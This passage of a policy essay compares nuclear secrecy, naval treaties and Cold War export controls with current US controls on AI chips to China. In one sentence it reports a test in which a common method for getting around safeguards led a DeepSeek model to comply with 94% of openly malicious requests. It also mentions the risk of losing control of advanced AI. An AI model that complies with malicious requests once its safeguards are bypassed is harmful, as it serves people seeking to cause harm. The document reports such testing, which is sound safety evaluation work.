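Some American officials preferred international control to a monopoly. In March 1946 a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report for the State Department. The group thought that inspections alone would not prevent countries from building bombs, so it proposed an international authority that would own all uranium mines and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a large advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its information and facilities in stages, and its bombs last. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

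Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch made the plan tougher before announcing it in June 1946. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources and allowed no country to veto the punishment of violators. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that began with American disarmament.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
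| First concession | The Soviet Union reveals its uranium resources | The United States destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Other measures | An international authority controls dangerous plants, and the United States gives up its bombs at the end | UN committees organise the exchange of information and check compliance |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

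Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have learned where Soviet uranium was, then abandoned the process and kept its bombs. The survey could also have given it targets for an attack. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviets had only two cards, their secret resources and their secret scientific progress, and that the plan required them to show both at once. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs without any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own. In the two-player game, each plan risked leaving the other side with the worst payoff, which goes to a player who holds back while its rival races.

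In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan for international control. Stalin had been committed to building a bomb since August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have made the Soviet Union feel exposed to attack. Many American officials also supported international control only as long as they had to give up little for it. The evidence about Soviet motives is thinner, because Zaidi and Dafoe rely mostly on histories of the American side.

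Secrecy further weakened American interest in a deal. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves expected the monopoly to last much longer and convinced Truman that it would. Critics struggled to challenge him because he controlled the information they needed and secrecy rules limited what they could say.

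### How much delay the United States bought

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how the agency's forecasts got worse as the date approached:

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
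| July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated their estimate of a Soviet bomb in 1953 even after the Soviet test, three days before Truman announced it. Their main mistake was concluding from old geological surveys that the Soviets did not have enough uranium. The United States and Britain had secretly bought up foreign supplies, and in December 1945 Groves claimed that they controlled 97% of the world's output. The richest ores were at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%.

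Analysts had a report from an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The Soviets could only have needed that much to make uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. Despite this evidence, the analysts kept to their estimates of Soviet ore and concluded that the uranium programme was going badly.

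Secrecy accounts for at most part of the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, because the Soviet Union would have needed years to build reactors and factories even if the United States had shared everything. The Manhattan Project took almost four years.

Soviet spies had obtained many of the most important secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was passing information to a Soviet courier in September 1945. In October, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, the head of the Soviet project received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway thinks the stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years.

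Those estimates suggest that without spies, secrecy might have delayed the first Soviet test until perhaps 1951. In practice it achieved less. Besides what their spies gave them, the Soviets had the Smyth Report, help from German scientists and, after Hiroshima, certainty that a bomb would work. The shortage of rich uranium was a real obstacle and may have delayed them more than secrecy about the design did. A total delay of months seems more likely than one of several years.

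### Whether the secrecy was worthwhile

A longer monopoly had some military value for the United States, because its bombs offset the Soviet Union's far larger number of soldiers in Europe. The benefit to the rest of the world is less clear. The two governments did not agree on controls during that time, and the American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. Some American generals and commentators wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

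Secrecy also made American military planning harder. In January 1946, planners who did not know the size of the arsenal drew up an attack that required 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

Weart defends the physicists' censorship of 1940, writing that "late may be far better than never". The case for it is good even if it made little difference to Germany, because nobody in 1940 could know that the German project would stall, and delaying a few papers did little harm. Zaidi and Dafoe mainly criticize what followed, when secrecy gave a few officials great power and protected their mistakes from scrutiny. They accept that secrecy can sometimes help diplomacy, for example by letting leaders make offers that the public would punish them for. But after the war, the United States was withholding information from people who could have corrected its policy, while the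 Soviet Union already had much of that information.

### Why controls on nuclear material worked better

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although the basic science has been public for decades. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, attribute much of this to the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Making it requires large plants or produces detectable emissions, whereas a small laboratory can assemble the weapon. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, therefore concentrate on the material. They can also check a country's stocks against its records to find missing material, but they can't detect a stolen design this way because it can be copied without removing the original.

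These controls have failed at times. Iraq hid a large nuclear programme from inspectors until 1991, and the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan ran a network that supplied nuclear technology illegally. There are also few nuclear powers partly because some countries that could build a bomb have not wanted one. Still, the limited controls that followed the Baruch Plan have lasted much longer than the American monopoly. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial controls may also be more feasible for superintelligence than a monopoly.

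### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material, since both are physical and hard to make. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, so limiting the material limits the number of bombs. But an AI developer who has used many chips to train a model once can then copy it to any suitable hardware. Engineers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. And chips have many more civilian uses than plutonium, so denying them to a country disrupts more civilian activity.

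A model's weights are easier to exploit than a bomb design. The Soviet Union still needed almost four years to build a bomb after it had the plan, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it. Protecting weights may therefore cause a longer delay than protecting bomb designs did, but a single theft can end it. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that nuclear-style inspections cannot stop misuse of open models, because people can run them on their own hardware and remove the safeguards. This is a strong objection to controls on existing open models, but it matters less for training new frontier models, which still requires large data centres.

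Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology. In 1940 nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal editor, which made censorship fairly easy, but AI companies have many ways to publish. They also earn money by giving customers access, so they lose more when access is restricted, though they have commercial reasons to keep secrets too. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe considered AI much more open than early nuclear technology. The contrast is weaker now that leading American companies keep their best models' weights private.

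Nuclear tests are hard to hide. The United States detected the Soviet explosion of 1949 from abroad and announced it before the Soviet Union did. But a company can train and test an AI model without outsiders learning what the model can do. A large data centre may be visible from space, but its size shows only how much computing power its owner might have. Governments would therefore need more intrusive inspections to verify a limit on AI capabilities than to verify a ban on nuclear tests.

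The military value of more nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such limit for AI, which would give a leader more reason to keep racing. But if Fearon is right that nuclear retaliation would still deter a country with superior AI, there may be a limit to what a large AI lead can achieve.

The most important difference may be that a country with a nuclear monopoly is safe from other countries' bombs and can keep its own under guard, whereas a country with a monopoly on advanced AI could still lose control of it. Denying AI to rivals therefore removes only part of the danger. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the danger of losing control, an agreement could be easier to reach than in 1946, when Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race. But after Hiroshima nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do, whereas governments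 still disagree about how likely they are to lose control of AI.

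## Earlier limits on warships, computers, encryption and satellites

Governments have also tried to limit technologies that lack a bottleneck as clear as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their own fleets. The United States later tried to keep advanced computers, encryption software and satellites from its rivals, sometimes with its allies and sometimes alone.

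### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all wanted to avoid the cost of a race to build battleships. The war had drained Britain's wealth, and Japan lacked the resources to keep up with the other two. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them under construction, if Britain and Japan made deep cuts too.

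The resulting treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships. These were warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), gives the tonnage that the three largest navies gave up, including unfinished ships:

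| | Capital ships given up (tons) | Treaty limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 771,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 591,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 415,000 | 315,000 |

France and Italy also signed, with limits of 175,000 tons each. The five countries agreed not to start any new capital ships for ten years, apart from two British ships and a few French and Italian ones. They also promised not to hand their warships over to other navies or build oversized ones for them.

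The treaty had no inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms agreements between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators considered any. Each government had to tell the others when it began a replacement ship and how large it would be, and naval officers at embassies watched for anything governments had not reported. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The study found that the signatories kept their promises, though this is more certain for the number of ships than for their weight, which outsiders could only estimate.

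The Pacific islands that Japan governed were harder to watch. Japan had promised not to fortify them, but no naval observers could visit, and American officers came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying them. Japanese records later did not support this belief, but by then it had helped persuade Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty.

A ban on new bases in much of the Pacific made the warship limits easier to accept. Japan, with three fifths of the American tonnage, was too weak to invade the eastern Pacific, and the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan without better bases. Each country was safer at home without becoming a greater threat to the other, which eased the security dilemma.

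The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, so navies competed to build heavy cruisers and submarines. Krepon calls the ten-year halt a fiction for this reason. That seems too harsh, since the treaty kept each cruiser to 10,000 tons, less than a third the size of a large battleship. But most of the gap was not closed until 1930, when a second treaty, signed in London, brought more than 70% of the three largest navies' warships under limits. It also extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

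Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) announced in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that Japan had given two years' notice that day. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios between the fleets. The 1968 study gives a further reason, that Japan's leaders now wanted an empire more than they wanted to save money. The American government had little to threaten them with, because it had not built all the ships the treaty allowed and the public opposed rearmament. Japan therefore had little reason to fear that the United States would race in response, which is the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

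The treaty probably caused only part of the pause in battleship building. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control usually reflects a state's willingness to limit its weapons and does not create it. American voters had already turned against President Wilson's plan for more than 50 major warships, according to a history by the U.S. Navy. But without the treaty, Japan might have kept building while the Americans did not, and the 1968 study suggests that the American navy would then have been further behind.

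### CoCom and Soviet computers

The same study found that countries broke arms limits imposed by victors far more often than limits they had negotiated, even when the imposed limits came with inspectors. Export controls are also imposed on their targets, who have good reason to evade them. From 1949 to 1994, up to 17 countries restricted sales of weapons and advanced technology to the Soviet Union and its allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which ran the main Western controls. Members could review and block each other's sales. According to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers more countries but doesn't let members veto each other's sales.

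The Soviet Union could not freely buy the best Western computers, so it copied them. Between 1967 and 1972 its engineers worked hard to learn how IBM's machines were built, and they based their first IBM-like computer on one smuggled through Poland. In 1988 American experts estimated that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the West in many computer technologies.

The controls caused only part of that lag. A planned economy gave Soviet firms little reason to innovate, and engineers who copy a finished machine start years behind its designers. According to another 1988 assessment, reported in Tech Insider's *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, the controls had kept some technologies out of communist countries, but American manufacturers were increasingly losing ground to competitors. CoCom may have delayed Soviet computing by several years, but nobody can separate its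 effect from that of the Soviet system.

Much controlled technology also leaked. The National Academies' 1987 review, *Balancing the National Interest*, drew on Soviet documents known as the Farewell papers. According to these papers, the Soviet Union met more than 3,500 specific requests for foreign hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. About 70% of the items it acquired in the West were under export controls. The controls evidently covered things the Soviet Union wanted but did not stop it from getting samples. Engineers can learn how a machine works from a sample, but they still need factories to make thousands of copies.

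Machine tools were a more serious loss because a buyer can use them to make other equipment for years. In a case that became public in 1987, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools in breach of CoCom's rules, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had supplied the computerised controls. The Soviet Union used them to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to detect. The authorities prosecuted two senior executives, but the Soviet Union already had the machines.

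CoCom's controls were only as effective as enforcement by its least careful member. The National Academies panel supported export controls that allies developed and applied together. The United States often set stricter controls than its allies, who, according to IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, gave more weight to commercial interests. When foreign companies could sell the same product, stricter American rules made American companies lose sales without keeping the product from the Soviet Union. This happened more often as other countries learned to make powerful computers and advanced machine tools.

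The panel estimated that the controls deprived the United States of 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The newspaper also reported a finding that the controls had not significantly improved American security. This finding is compatible with the panel's support for joint controls if the main problem was the extra American restrictions, which the panel recommended easing to match the rules of NATO allies. The National Academies review also warned that lost sales could leave companies with less to invest in new technology, including technology the military needed.

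### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export only software with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys. A computer that tries a million keys a second can test them all in about 13 days.

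Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of testing every possible key. At a million keys per second, testing every 56-bit key would take about 2,300 years, but a specialised machine is much faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built one for $250,000 that could break a 56-bit key in days. Limits on key length therefore left exported software vulnerable to any government with a modest budget, and eventually to criminals too.

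People abroad could get strong encryption without American companies. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters later published the program's source code as a book, which people in Europe scanned into computers. Foreign experts could also design strong encryption. In 2000 the US government chose a method invented by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

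The controls also became harder to defend as shopping and banking moved online. The government let banks use strong encryption abroad, and in 1999 it extended the exception to online merchants, health organisations and insurers. In January 2000 it relaxed the rules enough that many companies no longer needed separate American and international versions of their software. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude that the controls failed because academic publications and open-source software spread the knowledge, while industry pressed for change.

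The encryption controls did little to stop a foreign government or a careful criminal from finding a strong program. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for several years the international versions of American web browsers came with weak encryption. The controls may therefore have helped intelligence agencies read the messages of people who took no special care, who were also the least likely to be planning an attack.

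The controls continued to cause harm after they ended. In 2015, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing the old export versions, researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still supported them, and that an attacker could trick those sites and browsers into using one. The weakness affected Americans as well as foreigners.

### Satellites after 1999

The United States tightened its controls on satellites because of a suspected leak. In 1996 the government moved commercial satellites from its list of weapons to a list with looser rules. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-made satellite failed. American companies took part in the investigation, and officials feared that the companies' advice would help China build better missiles. Congress responded by returning satellites to the weapons list, where they remained from 1999 to 2014 (Hoffner, 2020, *The Myth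 of “ITAR-Free”*).

The rules covered American parts as well as complete satellites. A European manufacturer that used an American part could need permission from Washington to launch its satellite on a Chinese rocket. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites without such parts as "ITAR-free", a reference to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Some buyers also turned away from American manufacturers. In 2003, according to The Space Review, the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual American supplier, mainly because it feared the export rules.

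American satellite manufacturers seemed to lose a lot of business. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cited a trade association's statement that their share of the world market had fallen from 75% to 45% in less than two years. A 2007 study led by the Air Force found a smaller fall, from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Companies that answered its survey blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of the industry's foreign sales at the time. Breaking Defense reported that the Aerospace Industries Association estimated losses of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, more than three times as much per year.

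Hoffner disputes the usual explanation for the lost market share. The industry's figures record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often at least three years after the order, so many of the satellites launched in 1996–98 were ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were also on the weapons list. The first ITAR-free satellite did not reach orbit until April 2005, so it could not have reduced the American share before then. Meanwhile, the internet bubble had burst and several American satellite companies had gone bankrupt. The State Department also pointed to foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

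The American share later recovered to 69% in 2013, while the controls were still in force. By that year Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had given up its ITAR-free line. Investigators found that its most profitable model had all along contained American parts that suppliers had exported without licences.

These objections are strong evidence that the controls did not cause most of the fall, but the American share might still have been higher without them. The surveys are more direct evidence of lost sales, though companies had an interest in blaming the rules. In a government survey published in 2014, 223 respondents, about a fifth of those who answered, said the rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products. The controls probably reduced the industry's sales, but by less than the trade associations claimed.

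The benefits of the controls are even less clear. China developed its own communications satellite and sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela. Two decades after the American rules took effect, Hoffner recommended research into how much they had slowed China. Without an answer, nobody can judge whether the controls were worth the lost sales.

A restriction can also encourage rivals and allies to build substitutes before anyone cuts them off. The United States made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the risk of losing access led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Those systems also had other purposes, such as supporting local industry, so fear of denial does not explain all of the spending.

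### What made some limits last

The cases differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Easy to count | Suppliers | Allied agreement | Substitutes | Civilian demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Few | All five signatories | Cruisers, submarines and carriers | None |
| Computers | Partly | Few at first, more by the 1980s | Broad but uneven | Copies, years behind | High |
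| Encryption | No | Many | Partial | Available at once | High |
| Satellites | Yes | Few, but several abroad | Weak | Available within years | High |

Being able to count something matters most when rivals agree to a limit, because each needs to know that the other is complying. It helps less with an export ban. Satellites are easy to count, but European companies still sold them. The success of an export ban depends more on whether everyone who can supply the product takes part and how soon the target can find or make a substitute. CoCom included most of the important suppliers for decades, whereas the American satellite controls left out companies that could make the sales instead.

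Civilian demand gives domestic companies a reason to oppose restrictions, as software makers did in the 1990s, and gives foreign companies customers who can pay for a substitute. The battleship limit faced neither problem, because only taxpayers paid for battleships and the treaty saved them money.

Like the computers that CoCom controlled, advanced AI chips have few suppliers and high civilian demand. Open-weight models are more like encryption software, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. But the largest AI models need expensive hardware, whereas a 1990s home computer could run strong encryption. Chip controls could therefore limit how widely a country uses a model it has already downloaded.

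## United States controls on AI chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips from China. It has also restricted sales of chipmaking machines to slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

### Why governments can control chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the best ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. These firms all use some American software, parts or know-how. The United States claims authority over foreign products that depend on its technology, so it can forbid a Taiwanese factory from making a chip for a Chinese customer.

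Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and serving its users takes more. Anyone who smuggles chips on that scale needs front companies, warehouses and data centres with large power supplies, all of which investigators can look for. Newer chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so smugglers have to keep bringing in new ones.

### From the first ban to the H200

The Biden administration announced the first rules on 7 October 2022, stopping Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rules a landmark in US-China relations. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower connections. *Where the Chips Fall*, also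 from CSIS, concludes that officials put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

The limits on chipmaking also did not fully work. They were meant to keep Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than the 14-to-16-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

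The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, tightened them that autumn. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect in November and, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, dropped the test of connection speed. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 limit was 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area.

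In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies and other organisations to its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the same update exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls. The exemption was an attempt to avoid a problem CoCom had faced, in which allies made the sales that American companies could not.

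In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled some model weights. Companies and allies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had halted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but it allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

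In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, although it has more than three times the computing power that the 2023 limit allowed. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the new TPP limit, at about 36,000.

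The seller has to show that the exports will not delay deliveries to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test each shipment. For each chip model, such as Nvidia's H200, the seller can send China at most half as many units as it sells to American customers.

The fee gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it must screen for danger. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed sources, that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

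### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one. Export law covers the movement of goods, and a chip in a Malaysian data centre does not move when someone in Beijing uses it over the internet. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that they needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever those companies operated. But when a Chinese company rented chips owned by a Malaysian one, the Malaysian company was the buyer, so this requirement did not apply.

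A bill to give BIS clear authority over remote use of AI chips passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). In August, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, officials began to map how Chinese developers were legally renting Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

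The administration then acted without waiting for the Senate. BIS (2026) announced a rule, which took effect on 19 November, that had unusually been written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide chips if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar power, so the limit is low enough to catch even fairly modest training projects. Data centres whose computers are linked to each other count as one, so it is hard to avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several sites.

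The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption favours American cloud companies over their local competitors. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

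The controls still have gaps in December 2026. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also use data centres inside the United States from abroad. BIS has given data centres that already serve Chinese customers until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, but it mainly threatens to deny future chips to those that do not. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over the rental itself. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as a future measure.

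### How far the controls have limited China's supply

Huawei's output is the main evidence that China can't yet replace American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which put the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grew, as long as Nvidia's grew faster. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, but the gap is so large that including them would hardly change the conclusion.

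China's total supply of computing power is much larger than what Huawei provides. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States has about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use. Huawei's small output suggests that a good part of this supply comes from American chips, which Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled or rented.

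Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells data on the chip industry, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At one and a half to two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. They point out that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. This is weak evidence by itself, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes first, so a legal shipment of ordinary servers through Malaysia would create the same mismatch. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that went to China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

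Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. In November the government added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other organisations in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

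Renting chips abroad may have mattered as much as smuggling them into China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The November rule seems to have affected that business immediately. Nanos and colleagues describe reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for such projects.

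Anthropic reports that leaders of top Chinese laboratories name a lack of computing power as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose these remarks to support its case, and an executive who wants to buy Nvidia chips has reason to stress how much they matter. However, the remarks are more credible because they contradict the Chinese government's line.

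### Why a narrow gap between models does not settle the matter

Critics of the controls can point out that estimates of the American lead in AI models have fallen from years in late 2022, when the controls began, to months in 2026. These estimates come from different methods, so comparisons between them are unreliable, but they provide no evidence that China fell further behind while the controls were in force.

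The effect of the controls depends on how far behind China would have been without them, so a narrow gap does not show that they failed. If China is seven months behind with the controls, they added six months to the gap if it would otherwise have been one month behind, and nothing if it would have been seven months behind anyway. Anthropic believes that without controls China would have equalled or overtaken the United States, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

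The gap might stay narrow even if chips matter a great deal. Chinese developers could rent American chips until November 2026, so their models show only what was possible under a ban with a large loophole. They could also learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models. In addition, a ranking of the best models does not measure how many people a country can serve with them. A shortage of chips may appear first as slow service, high prices or limits on use.

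A better test would compare Chinese companies that relied heavily on renting chips abroad with those, such as Meituan, that have trained models on Chinese chips. If access to American chips matters, the first group should lose ground to the second in 2027, among companies with similar staff and budgets. Comparing China with the United States over the same period would be less informative, because several things changed at once. In late November, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) described American laboratories acting against the copying of their models in the same month that the government acted on smuggling and rented chips. The action against copying should affect both groups of Chinese companies, so a difference between them would suggest that access to chips matters.

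### The case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI models by 2028 if they acted quickly. It proposed stopping chip smuggling and China's use of chips offshore, tightening restrictions on chipmaking tools and their maintenance, preventing the copying of American models and promoting American AI abroad.

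Anthropic's main argument is political. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI to strengthen its armed forces and to automate surveillance and repression, which until now have needed large numbers of willing people. Anthropic cites its Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, as an example of why a lead matters. It gave the model to selected partners in April, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

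Anthropic also expects a close race to make companies hurry to release models and governments hesitate to regulate them. It thinks Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, since only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test that used a common method to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Slowing such developers could reduce the danger even if American companies took no extra precautions.

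The argument for acting now depends on AI speeding up its own development. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods. The resulting models then help design their successors. If this loop is strong, a small advantage in chips today could grow into a large one. Rhodium Group identifies the strength of the loop as the central dispute, since controls are worth much less if self-improvement is gradual.

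Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it proposes. Chinese developers compete with it for customers, often at much lower prices, and American companies could buy the chips that China cannot. This is a reason to discount claims that outsiders cannot check, such as how far behind China would be without copying, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Anthropic adds that a large lead would make it easier to engage with China on safety. The model by Roussel and colleagues only partly supports this, because in it a modest widening of the gap can rule out a joint pause. The model cannot establish whether a 12-month lead would help or hurt.

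### Whether controls speed up substitutes

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others in the industry argue that tighter controls only push China to make its own chips, while sales keep it dependent on American ones. Nvidia would earn a great deal from those sales. Chinese officials and state media also call the controls futile, but they have an interest in persuading Washington to drop them, and the Chinese government would gain little from that if the controls made no difference.

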